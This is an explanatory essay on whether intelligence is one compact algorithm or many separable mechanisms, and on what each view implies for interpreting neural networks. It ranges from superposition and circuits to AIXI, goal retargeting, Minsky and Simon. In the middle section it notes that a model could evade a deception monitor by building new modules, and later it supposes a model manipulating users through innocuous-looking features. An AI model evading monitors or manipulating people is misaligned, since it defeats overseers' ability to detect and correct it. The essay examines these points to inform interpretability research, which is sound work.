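# One Algorithm or Many Mechanisms: What the Structure of Intelligence Implies for Interpretability

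## Two pictures of intelligence and what it means to understand a network

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about how intelligence is structured. Some hold that the ability to solve many kinds of problems rests on one compact procedure. Others hold that it comes from a large collection of specialised mechanisms, and they disagree among themselves about whether those mechanisms could be separated and studied individually. The question matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that cause it. The explanation might be short if the network runs one short procedure, but it would be much longer if the network runs a hundred thousand unrelated ones. If those procedures all share the same machinery, it is also unclear where an investigator should begin.

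### Networks and their parts

Developers write very little of what a modern AI system does. They choose a training procedure and an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of arithmetic operations. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, learns by receiving a stretch of text and assigning probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A number called the loss measures how poor the prediction was. For every adjustable number in the network, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction. The program repeats this process over an enormous body of text.

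Those adjustable numbers are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a given input, so every input produces a new set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone can print out the weights of an open model, but the printout consists of billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

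To make sense of a network, researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that an earlier team found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When experimenters set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said its physical form was the bridge. The second finding is more important because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes, whereas a pattern could accompany mentions of the bridge without having any such effect.

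A single neuron can respond both to images of cats and to images of cars, which makes a network harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) points out that if each neuron stood for one feature, complete interpretation would be as tractable as describing every neuron and its connections. The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several features is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can give each feature one of these directions, and the resulting interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

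A toy model shows this trade-off by compressing a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then estimating the original as *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers nonetheless rely on tools inspired by the idea, especially the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features.

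A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing which behaviours get worse. Activation patching is a gentler variant that replaces some activations with those from a different input. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from the wrong input. A faithful explanation, one that matches how the network computes its output and not just what it outputs, should pass both tests, but few do so cleanly. Circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues, partly because networks often have backup routes to the same answer.

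### Understanding and verification

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define someone as understanding a network's decision-making to the extent that knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Verification, by contrast, means showing that a model has a stated property on all inputs of a stated kind, not only on those tested.

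People can verify a network's accuracy without understanding how it works, and the reverse is also possible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can run all 16,777,216 possible inputs, which establishes a network's accuracy with certainty but doesn't show how the network finds the maximum. The researchers also worked out the main mechanism, in which the network gives far more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever receives the attention. That insight did not by itself yield a strong guarantee, since small unexplained errors might add up on some input, but it did allow verification with less computation. A proof that used part of what they had learned took about four million times less arithmetic than running every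 input. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%, while the true figure was 99.9%.

No one can check a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and real prompts are far longer. Anyone who wants a guarantee about such a model has to exploit some structure in it, so it matters how the model's intelligence is organized.

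### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

Writers in this debate usually use "general intelligence" to mean a capacity to learn and act well across very different domains. The reference entry *general intelligence* illustrates this by comparing bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which are born able to build dams, with a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The 2022 forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* starts from a shorter definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "efficient cross-domain optimisation", and contrasts two ways general intelligence could work.

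According to the compact hypothesis, some optimisation algorithms work efficiently across real-world domains without being composed of narrower algorithms. Without the efficiency requirement, the hypothesis would be trivial, because random search eventually solves every finite problem. The restriction to real-world domains is needed because theorems on search rule out an algorithm that beats all others averaged over every conceivable problem. According to the ensemble hypothesis, such algorithms do not exist or are hopelessly slow, and general intelligence consists in selecting, generating and combining many narrow optimisers, each suited to some class of problems.

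"Compact" here means non-composite, not short. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, can be defined in a few lines of mathematics. Yet the post's author did not count it as compact, presumably because it pools an endless collection of separate programs. The practical difference between the hypotheses is whether learning transfers. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one field should bring improvement in others, whereas an ensemble would have to learn each field separately. The author, whose main interest was how fast AI could improve, leaned towards the ensemble but described the post as exploratory and unconfident.

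One commenter objected that there are three imaginable kinds of agent:

- a "simple" agent, which applies a single process to every task without internal adaptation;
- a "universally adaptable" agent, which needs special-purpose processes but can build them on the fly;
- an "ensemble specialized" agent, which has a set of special-purpose processes and limited ability to go beyond them.

The author replied that "ensemble" had mostly meant the adaptable agent, since a fixed stock of skills could never cover the range of possible problems. The commenter placed humans on a spectrum between adaptable and specialised. The adaptable agent is harder to interpret because researchers would need to understand both how it builds new processes and what its existing ones do. If they understood only how it builds them, they might predict how it would take up an unfamiliar game but still not know what it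 does when it plays chess. A complete catalogue of its existing processes could be out of date within a day.

### What exactly is simple?

The claim that intelligence is simple may concern the learning rule, the computation the trained model performs, or the knowledge it stores, and these can differ enormously in complexity. The training procedure described above fits on a page, whatever network it produces. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* attributes the simplicity to a general learning algorithm that shapes the rest of the system. This view could be right without helping interpretability researchers, because the learning rule is the one part of the system they don't need to reverse-engineer.

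A system's computation can also be simple when its knowledge is complex. Beckmann and Queloz cite "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary system that mimics intelligence by looking up each input in a massive table and reading off the output. The lookup is simple, and all the complexity is in the table. Less extreme cases are similar. The commenter who distinguished the three agents remarked that even a wholly general process, once it becomes good at chess, will have learned about specific configurations of pieces, and that this knowledge will not help it at Go. Another forum comment, under the post *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning*, argues that a general algorithm is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a suite of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give the right answer on some class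 of inputs and carry no guarantee elsewhere. If that is right, a researcher could find the general algorithm inside a network and still have most of the network left to explain. The researcher would also have to work out how to separate the algorithm from the knowledge, because the network stores both in its weights.

### Number and separability

Whether a system's mechanisms can be separated is a different question from how many it has. If a thousand circuits each used their own weights, a researcher could remove any one and leave the rest intact, but if they shared nearly all their weights, changing one would disturb hundreds. Even a single algorithm may have steps that nobody can examine in isolation.

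The standard test of whether two functions are separable comes from the study of brain damage. It looks for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and a much rarer defect has the opposite pattern. Researchers can look for the same thing in networks by ablating parts of them, provided they know which parts to ablate. Single neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) are the obvious candidates, but Sharkey and colleagues report that these tend to serve several purposes and that some representations seem to spread over many layers. This counts against those particular units but leaves open whether better-chosen ones would show a double dissociation.

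Much of the debate treats the two questions as one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), for instance, argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity and that having it simply means being able to reach many different goals in many different settings. Accepting this rules out the one-algorithm view, on which general intelligence rests on one compact procedure that applies across domains, but leaves two others open. On the separable-parts view, intelligence is many mechanisms that researchers can isolate and understand one at a time. On the no-short-description view, the learned content is too large or too entangled for anyone to summarise without losing what matters.

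### A table and a rule

The length of an explanation can be measured in bits, and the length of the shortest possible description of something is its Kolmogorov complexity. Addition modulo 113, for example, has a short description: add two numbers between 0 and 112, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. So 100 plus 50 makes 37.

One way to describe the function is a table with an answer for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer takes seven bits, so the table takes 89,383 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The rule, (a+b)%113, is nine characters of code, or 72 bits in a language that already has addition and remainders. Someone who notices only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter can still cut the table to 6,441 entries. If the table were filled with random numbers, almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the table itself.

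Checking the whole table takes 12,769 sums, because a correct entry is no evidence that any other entry is correct. The rule can be verified with one short argument. Two numbers no larger than 112 add up to at most 224, so a single subtraction is always enough to bring the result back into range. With a modulus of a million, the table grows to a trillion entries, but the argument stays the same length.

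With a network, we also need to check whether it follows the rule. A network that has memorised the table and one that calculates will give the same answer for every pair and differ only internally. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the pairs for this modulus. It eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, which memorised pairs alone could not explain, but it used a kind of trigonometry instead of ordinary addition and subtraction. The nine-character rule therefore describes that network's outputs very well but misdescribes how it computes them.

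*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns the contrast into a measure, judging how well someone understands a component by how little computation they need to check its behaviour on all inputs. Running the component on every input counts as zero understanding, however accurate the resulting list is. This strict measure fits the example, since someone with the full table can answer any question about the function without being able to explain it.

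### When understanding is tractable

Understanding a network is tractable when it has an explanation that is short enough to work through, faithful enough to rely on, and feasible to find. A short explanation may exist but be impractical to find; Barez and colleagues count researchers' time and slow experiments as obstacles, along with computing power. Making an explanation shorter also tends to make it less faithful, a tension that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats as basic to judging any explanation of a network. When Gross and colleagues cut the arithmetic in their proof about networks that pick the largest of four numbers by a further factor of about sixteen, the accuracy they could guarantee fell from 95% to 70%, though the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged. How much loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. An explanation that covers four fifths of a behaviour is enough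 for an engineer looking for the likely cause of a common error, but not for someone who has to rule out a rare and dangerous action, which may come from the remaining fifth.

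## The view that intelligence is one compact algorithm

Michael Nielsen argues in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, that nobody should rule out a simple explanation of intelligence just because brains look complicated. He compares the variety of human thought to that of comets, planets and tides, which seemed to have little in common until Newton explained them all with one law of gravity. The analogy shows only that a simple explanation is possible. Two stronger arguments for the one-algorithm view are that a general agent has a one-line mathematical definition and that the human genome is far too short to describe a brain's wiring.

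### A general agent in one line

The definition builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method starts with every program that a universal computer could run and discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print it next.

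Suppose the data are twenty alternating digits, 0101 and so on, ending in 1. A very short program prints 01 forever. Another prints twenty alternating digits and then only ones, but it needs extra code to make the switch. If the extra code takes ten bits, the method gives this program 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so between the two it strongly favours 0 as the next digit. If the next digit is 1 instead, the method rules out the shorter program and predicts with the longer one. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no method has a lower total prediction error on average over all computable environments.

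In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this predictor to AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, which has to act as well as predict. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its action in cycle *k* as follows:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle the agent plans for.
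- aₖ is the action in cycle *k*, oₖ is the observation that follows (a camera image, say), and rₖ is the reward, which is a number.
- *U* is a universal computer, and *q* is a program for it that represents one hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, the program prints a series of observations and rewards.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits.
- Σ adds up over all the possibilities written beneath it, max takes the value of the best action, and arg max returns that action itself.

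The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, extended to programs that respond to actions. The bracket before it is the total future reward. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the agent's best action at each later step.

Suppose one cycle remains and two programs fit everything the agent has seen. In the 10-bit program, lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives none. In the 12-bit program, A gives none and B gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 1/5 × 3 = 0.6 for B, and AIXI pulls A. If B gave 5 in the 12-bit program, its expected reward would be 1.0 and AIXI would pull B.

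The formula has no terms specific to vision, language or chess. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter sees no reason in principle why ideal intelligent behaviour shouldn't have a simple description from which most of its familiar traits emerge. Hutter and Shane Legg used the same idea to define a measure of intelligence based on an agent's expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

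No computer can run AIXI, however, because some of the candidate programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Hutter describes it as more of a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI shows that general intelligence can have a short specification, but not that a program fast enough to use would be equally short. The formula also keeps the agent's beliefs, goal and planning in separate terms, so someone could replace the reward with a different goal without changing the rest. Much of the hope for interpretability under the one-algorithm view depends on trained models having a similar division.

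### How much a genome can hold

Nielsen uses the genome to estimate a limit on how complicated the brain's design can be. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and describing each with just ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs. At two bits per pair, that difference takes 250 million bits to specify. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits, which is about half a billion times shorter than the description of the connections. At about one bit per letter of English, 125 million bits is equivalent to 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. A group of specialists could hope to understand a text of that length between them.

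This figure covers only the differences between people and chimpanzees, and Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie in what they share. But even the whole genome is only 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who defended a version of the one-algorithm view in 2025, adds that the genome also has to specify hair follicles and every other part of the body. Yet people have invented computers and rockets, and evolution could not have prepared the brain for each of these separately.

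The limit rules out a genome that lists every connection, but 25 million words could still describe five thousand separate mechanisms at five thousand words each. Nielsen doesn't expect anyone to find a program of under a thousand lines that produces artificial intelligence, although he thinks researchers should work as if one existed, because optimists try more things. The argument also covers only what is present before learning. One critic of Byrnes pointed out that a brain needs years of upbringing before it can do science. Byrnes replied that children who grow up without any grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. But the genome still doesn't contain specific knowledge that adults have learned, such as how rockets work.

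### Where the core would be

Some proponents accept this and place the core in the learning rule. Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, imagines opening up such a machine before it has had any experience and finding a small amount of code for learning and a large store filled with noise. He expects the innate part to be extremely small in bits compared with what the machine eventually learns. He treats AIXI as one way to formalise the idea but calls it "dumb as a rock" in practice, and warns that no usable version will fit into a few lines of mathematics.

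Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is also a learning algorithm. He places it in the cortex and cites the cortex's fairly uniform structure as evidence. He thinks large language models lack this algorithm and compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. He compares the situation to the study of cause and effect, which was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on one consumer graphics card, but nobody can test this until someone finds the algorithm.

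Other writers expect training to build the core inside the model. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis describes general intelligence as an algorithm that can produce good heuristics for any environment, and argues that a system either has it or doesn't. Ruthenis offers two precedents. The first is Turing-completeness, since a computer that falls just short of it cannot run every computation. The second is probability theory, which is the only system that meets a few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty. Intelligence may be constrained in the same way. The world is larger than any mind within it, so an agent has to summarise the world in abstractions, and it must be able to handle any abstraction because it can't know in advance which ones it will need. Ruthenis concludes that there is only one way to be generally capable and that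 humans already have it.

A commenter replied that very simple systems are Turing-complete, so if intelligence has a similar threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago. The commenter added that planning, mathematics and art had each seemed to require a general core until engineers built systems that could do them without one. Ruthenis answered that if there were no threshold, octopuses should succeed by methods that people can't follow, but people can always work out why an animal's plan succeeds. This is weak evidence for a single algorithm, because a large enough collection of mechanisms could also let people understand everything an octopus does.

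If Ruthenis is right, interpretability researchers have much less to find. Every general mind would run the same algorithm, so a method for locating it in one model should work on others. Ruthenis also holds that each step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, whatever it may be, so the algorithm would take its goal as an input. A researcher who found where the goal enters could read or replace it.

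The same account implies that tools that catalogue a model's existing parts could miss important behavior. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a module for deception is active, a model that can build new modules might achieve the same result another way without triggering the alarm. Ruthenis adds that the general algorithm could start out so weak that researchers could ignore it and still explain nearly everything the model does. Their methods would then seem to work until the algorithm took over.

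### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth turned the idea of a replaceable goal into a proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), whose subtitle is "Just Retarget the Search". By search he means a process that can take many different goals and look for plans to achieve them. Given good enough interpretability tools, the proposal has three steps:

1. Find the model's own concept of what its developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
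2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its goal.

For example, if a model had been planning for high ratings from its users, the developers would replace "high ratings" with "what the user intends" as its goal. The model would keep its knowledge and planning skill. This would solve inner alignment, the problem that a trained model may pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to compose it from the model's concepts, since a ready-made one may not exist, and repeat the procedure during training. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could then be disastrous.

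Wentworth explicitly assumes that the model has a suitable concept and that training produces a general-purpose search. The proposal also needs planning to be separable from the world-model, the part of the network that holds its knowledge of the world. Otherwise, changing the goal could damage that knowledge. Planning must also have a much shorter description than the world-model, or finding it would be about as hard as interpreting the whole network. AIXI meets these last two conditions by construction, but a trained network may meet neither.

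In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the search would be worth retargeting. He argued that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, in which case most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, which may still favour the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules specialised for winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, its tables of endgame positions would be useless and it would need new rules for judging moves.

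Wentworth replied that a general search can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit. This distance is a useful guide between any two points, so the same heuristic works when the goal changes. People also seem to have a search that accepts new goals. Wentworth described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A search can call itself on smaller problems, so he would replace only the top-level goal and let the model set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained model could have this architecture but expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training.

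The exchange leaves open whether models contain such a process, and it may be hard to recognise one. *Searching for Search* points out that there are clear examples of search but no good account of what else would count as search. Retargeting also gains little from partial success, because a researcher who has found half of a search process has nothing to retarget. Partial success is more useful in debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other. Shah noted that a system could point to its opponent's thoughts about making pathogens even if the tools revealed little else.

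### Facts that have to be learned

Byrnes himself argued in 2025 that a simple core algorithm would not be enough to make an AI interpretable. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about AI built from billions of inscrutable numbers, and asked how an intelligent machine would know that tires are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes immensely long, since there are many kinds of tires, some aren't black, and muddy ones don't look black. Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers the facts. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky clearly counted GPT-3 as inscrutable.

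Changing the format of what the machine learns wouldn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Byrnes imagined a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows. A reader would learn almost nothing from seeing that one numbered node connects to another with a strength of 0.034. A machine with only 175,000 numbers would be too small, since an average adult knows 20,000 words.

Several people replied that the hope had been for a better learning algorithm, one that stores concepts in a known format. Researchers could then understand how the machine uses a concept even if it had a billion of them. One person imagined separate modules for forming beliefs, choosing actions and scoring outcomes, each simple enough to prove things about. Another answered that earlier theorists had assumed this separation, but language models mix knowledge and decision-making together in one network. A third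 cited Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor of complex sequences must itself be complex.

The most hopeful reply compared a trained model to AIXI. Its author argued that people could accept an inscrutable world-model as long as they could read the values. These might be very simple, and researchers could replace them if training had left them unreadable. But inside the model, a goal such as "protect humans" can refer only to the model's own concept of a human. As the author conceded when pressed, that concept may be missing or may differ slightly from ours, and a powerful optimiser could exploit the difference. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) likewise warns that the relevant concepts may exist in a model but be very fuzzy. A researcher who works on AIXI called this the very hard part, because AIXI's beliefs are arbitrary programs, and a program need not contain a part that stands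 for a human.

An AI's beliefs can also change how it pursues a goal that researchers have read correctly. One participant imagined an AI that wants only paperclips but believes it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it does some unrelated thing. Whether its goal looked harmless or dangerous would depend on a belief stored elsewhere in the network. Researchers who read the model's values could therefore skip what it knows about tires, but they would still have to interpret the concepts its goal refers to and the beliefs that connect the goal to its actions.

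## The view that intelligence is many mechanisms that can be studied one at a time

Michael Nielsen took Newton's law of gravity as a model for what a theory of intelligence might look like. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought the comparison was misleading. The introduction to his article *Logical vs. Analogical* summarises his position that AI has nothing like Maxwell's equations, which unify electricity and magnetism, and that engineers should therefore build systems from diverse components.

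### A society of agents

Minsky reached this view in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert ran a project at MIT in which a robot looked at a structure made of children's blocks and built a copy with a mechanical hand. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they found that no single method was adequate even for this task. The robot could rarely determine an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. The builders eventually wrote hundreds of small programs, with names such as Move, See and Grasp.

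Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) applies the same idea to people. In his account, a mind consists of many agents, each so simple that it needs no intelligence of its own. "The trick is that there is no trick," he writes in the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*. He thinks the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of its methods.

Singh explains that an agent is by definition simple enough to understand, which would seem to help interpretability, but each agent may represent knowledge in its own way, so a researcher who has understood one might have to start again with the next. Researchers also need to understand how agents are connected. Minsky's example in *Components and Connections* is Builder, which stacks blocks with the help of simpler agents such as Find, Get and Put. Nobody could predict what Builder does from a list of these agents without also knowing which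 ones work for which. In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky suspects that much of the mind's power comes from the messy ways its agents cross-connect. He therefore strongly supports the idea that intelligence is many mechanisms, but gives much less support to the idea that people can study them one at a time.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a reason to expect complex systems to have separable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

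Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units, but each takes only ten steps, so the probability of finishing one without interruption is 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work to each interruption, while Hora loses about five. Simon estimated that Tempus would take roughly four thousand times as long to make a watch. He didn't think anyone should apply this figure to biology, but he concluded that the complex systems evolution produces would mostly be made of stable parts within parts, because others would take too long to evolve.

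Many such systems are what Simon called nearly decomposable, which means that they have two properties:

- In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each part depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, although the rooms may still differ. The whole building takes several days to reach an even temperature. After those first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

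Simon described this with a table of numbers *r*ᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, below a small number *ε* for neighbours on opposite sides of a thick wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal. Researchers could make a similar table of how strongly a network's components affect one another. If the separable-parts view is right, some way of choosing and ordering the components would reveal blocks.

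Simon acknowledged that extremely few conceivable systems have this structure, although he thought it was common in nature. He also considered the possibility that it only seems common because people fail to notice or understand whatever lacks it. The watchmaker argument also may not apply to neural networks. Training starts with all the weights in place and adjusts them together, rather than assembling a network from loose parts that could fall apart, so there is no obvious need for stable subassemblies.

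### Supersystems and services

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), an early account of how intelligence works, calls it "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Yudkowsky blamed AI's earlier failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything. He thought that human ancestors had evolved one subsystem after another for other reasons, until together the subsystems made general intelligence possible. His theory had five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People often cite him in support of the one-algorithm view, and his definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation can sound like a description of a single procedure, but the definition concerns what intelligence achieves, not how it works.

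Yudkowsky stressed that these subsystems depend on one another and that many are specialised for internal functions instead of particular tasks. He compared them to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen and so supports everything a person does, not just one activity such as hunting. Ablating a component like this in a network would damage every behaviour at once, so researchers would learn that it was important but not what it did. Yet physiologists understand the heart well, because they can describe what goes into it and what comes out. Parts that depend heavily on one another can still be understood individually if the connections between them are simple enough.

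Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could consist of many separate AI systems, each providing a service such as translation. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could take on unfamiliar tasks even if no single system could. Drexler accepted that the deep-learning methods inside each service might remain opaque, but people could still limit what a service does by restricting the information and resources it receives. The services would be easy to separate because engineers had built them separately, which doesn't help with a single network that translates, writes code and gives advice using the same weights.

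### The no-free-lunch argument

The most general argument for specialised mechanisms draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search in the 1990s. Roughly, any two search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens boxes until they find a coin will succeed with the first box in four arrangements, by the second in six, and by the third in seven. The order makes no difference, and it doesn't help to choose the next box based on what was in the last one, because across all eight arrangements the contents of one box are no evidence about another. A method can do better than another on some problems only by doing worse on others. This suggests that a system that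 has to be good at chess, vision and language will need a different method for each.

The usual reply is that the theorems count all possible problems equally, but real problems have structure. Suppose 1,000 boxes in a row contain numbers that rise to a single peak and then fall. Opening two neighbouring boxes in the middle shows which side the peak is on. A searcher who keeps repeating this on the half that remains can find the peak after opening about 20 boxes. The same procedure works for any row with this shape, whether the numbers are heights, prices or temperatures.

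A general method therefore doesn't have to work on every conceivable problem. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggests that it could perform better on problems that are more likely to occur in reality. Solomonoff induction similarly gives more weight to worlds that short programs can generate. Simon described how most things are only weakly connected to most other things, a regularity that a general method might also exploit. The theorems show that every successful method relies on assumptions about its problems, but they leave open whether a few assumptions could cover most of the problems people care about.

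### Splitting a network into features

Researchers can't run a large network on every possible input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs doesn't solve this problem, because almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Programmers can understand unfamiliar software without trying every input by reading its code, which is a finite description of what the program does in all cases. Olah thinks a network's weights could serve the same purpose.

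To read code, a programmer needs to know what the variables stand for. The line *y* = *x* + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* are. A network's activations correspond to a program's memory, and they have too many possible states to list. Olah concludes that researchers have to split the activations into pieces they can understand independently.

Simon's essay illustrates how much work this could save with the example of a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts. When the parts are independent, the total work is the sum of the work for each part rather than the product.

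Olah considers separable features more important than separable modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he finds the thought of a program whose memory has no meaningful variables "terrifying". Once researchers know the features, they can read each weight as a connection between two of them. He doesn't expect this to give a short explanation, and thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

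In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that features could eventually help verify claims such as "this model will never manipulate us", which cover every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. He suggests that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, and so have a way to address all of a model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

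The plan requires researchers to undo superposition and find every feature, including rare ones. A feature for a little-known person might be active on fewer than one token in a million, and nobody knows in advance how many features there are, so an incomplete list could easily look complete. The list might also be too long to check. Olah hopes that features belong to families, such as features for a given word in a given language, which researchers could understand as a group. He would use AI to automate the work if necessary, but worries about whether people could trust that AI.

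Even a complete list of features would reveal a danger only if it were visible in individual features or in combinations that researchers thought to examine. A model could manipulate someone using features for their name, their worries and a friendly tone, all of which also occur in harmless conversations. As Lewis Smith notes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, this research also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many of the quantities they compute as directions in their activations. If a dangerous computation used quantities represented differently, a list of directions could miss it.

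### A bag of heuristics

Smith also suggested that circuits may be more fundamental than features, which might sometimes be only a by-product of what the circuits compute. The 2024 forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* takes up this idea and proposes that researchers study heuristics instead. It defines a heuristic as any simple, local and understandable function that a network learns from its training data. One heuristic might add "professional basketball player" when the network reads "Michael Jordan". Another might increase the evidence for a dog when the network detects a dog's ears and snout.

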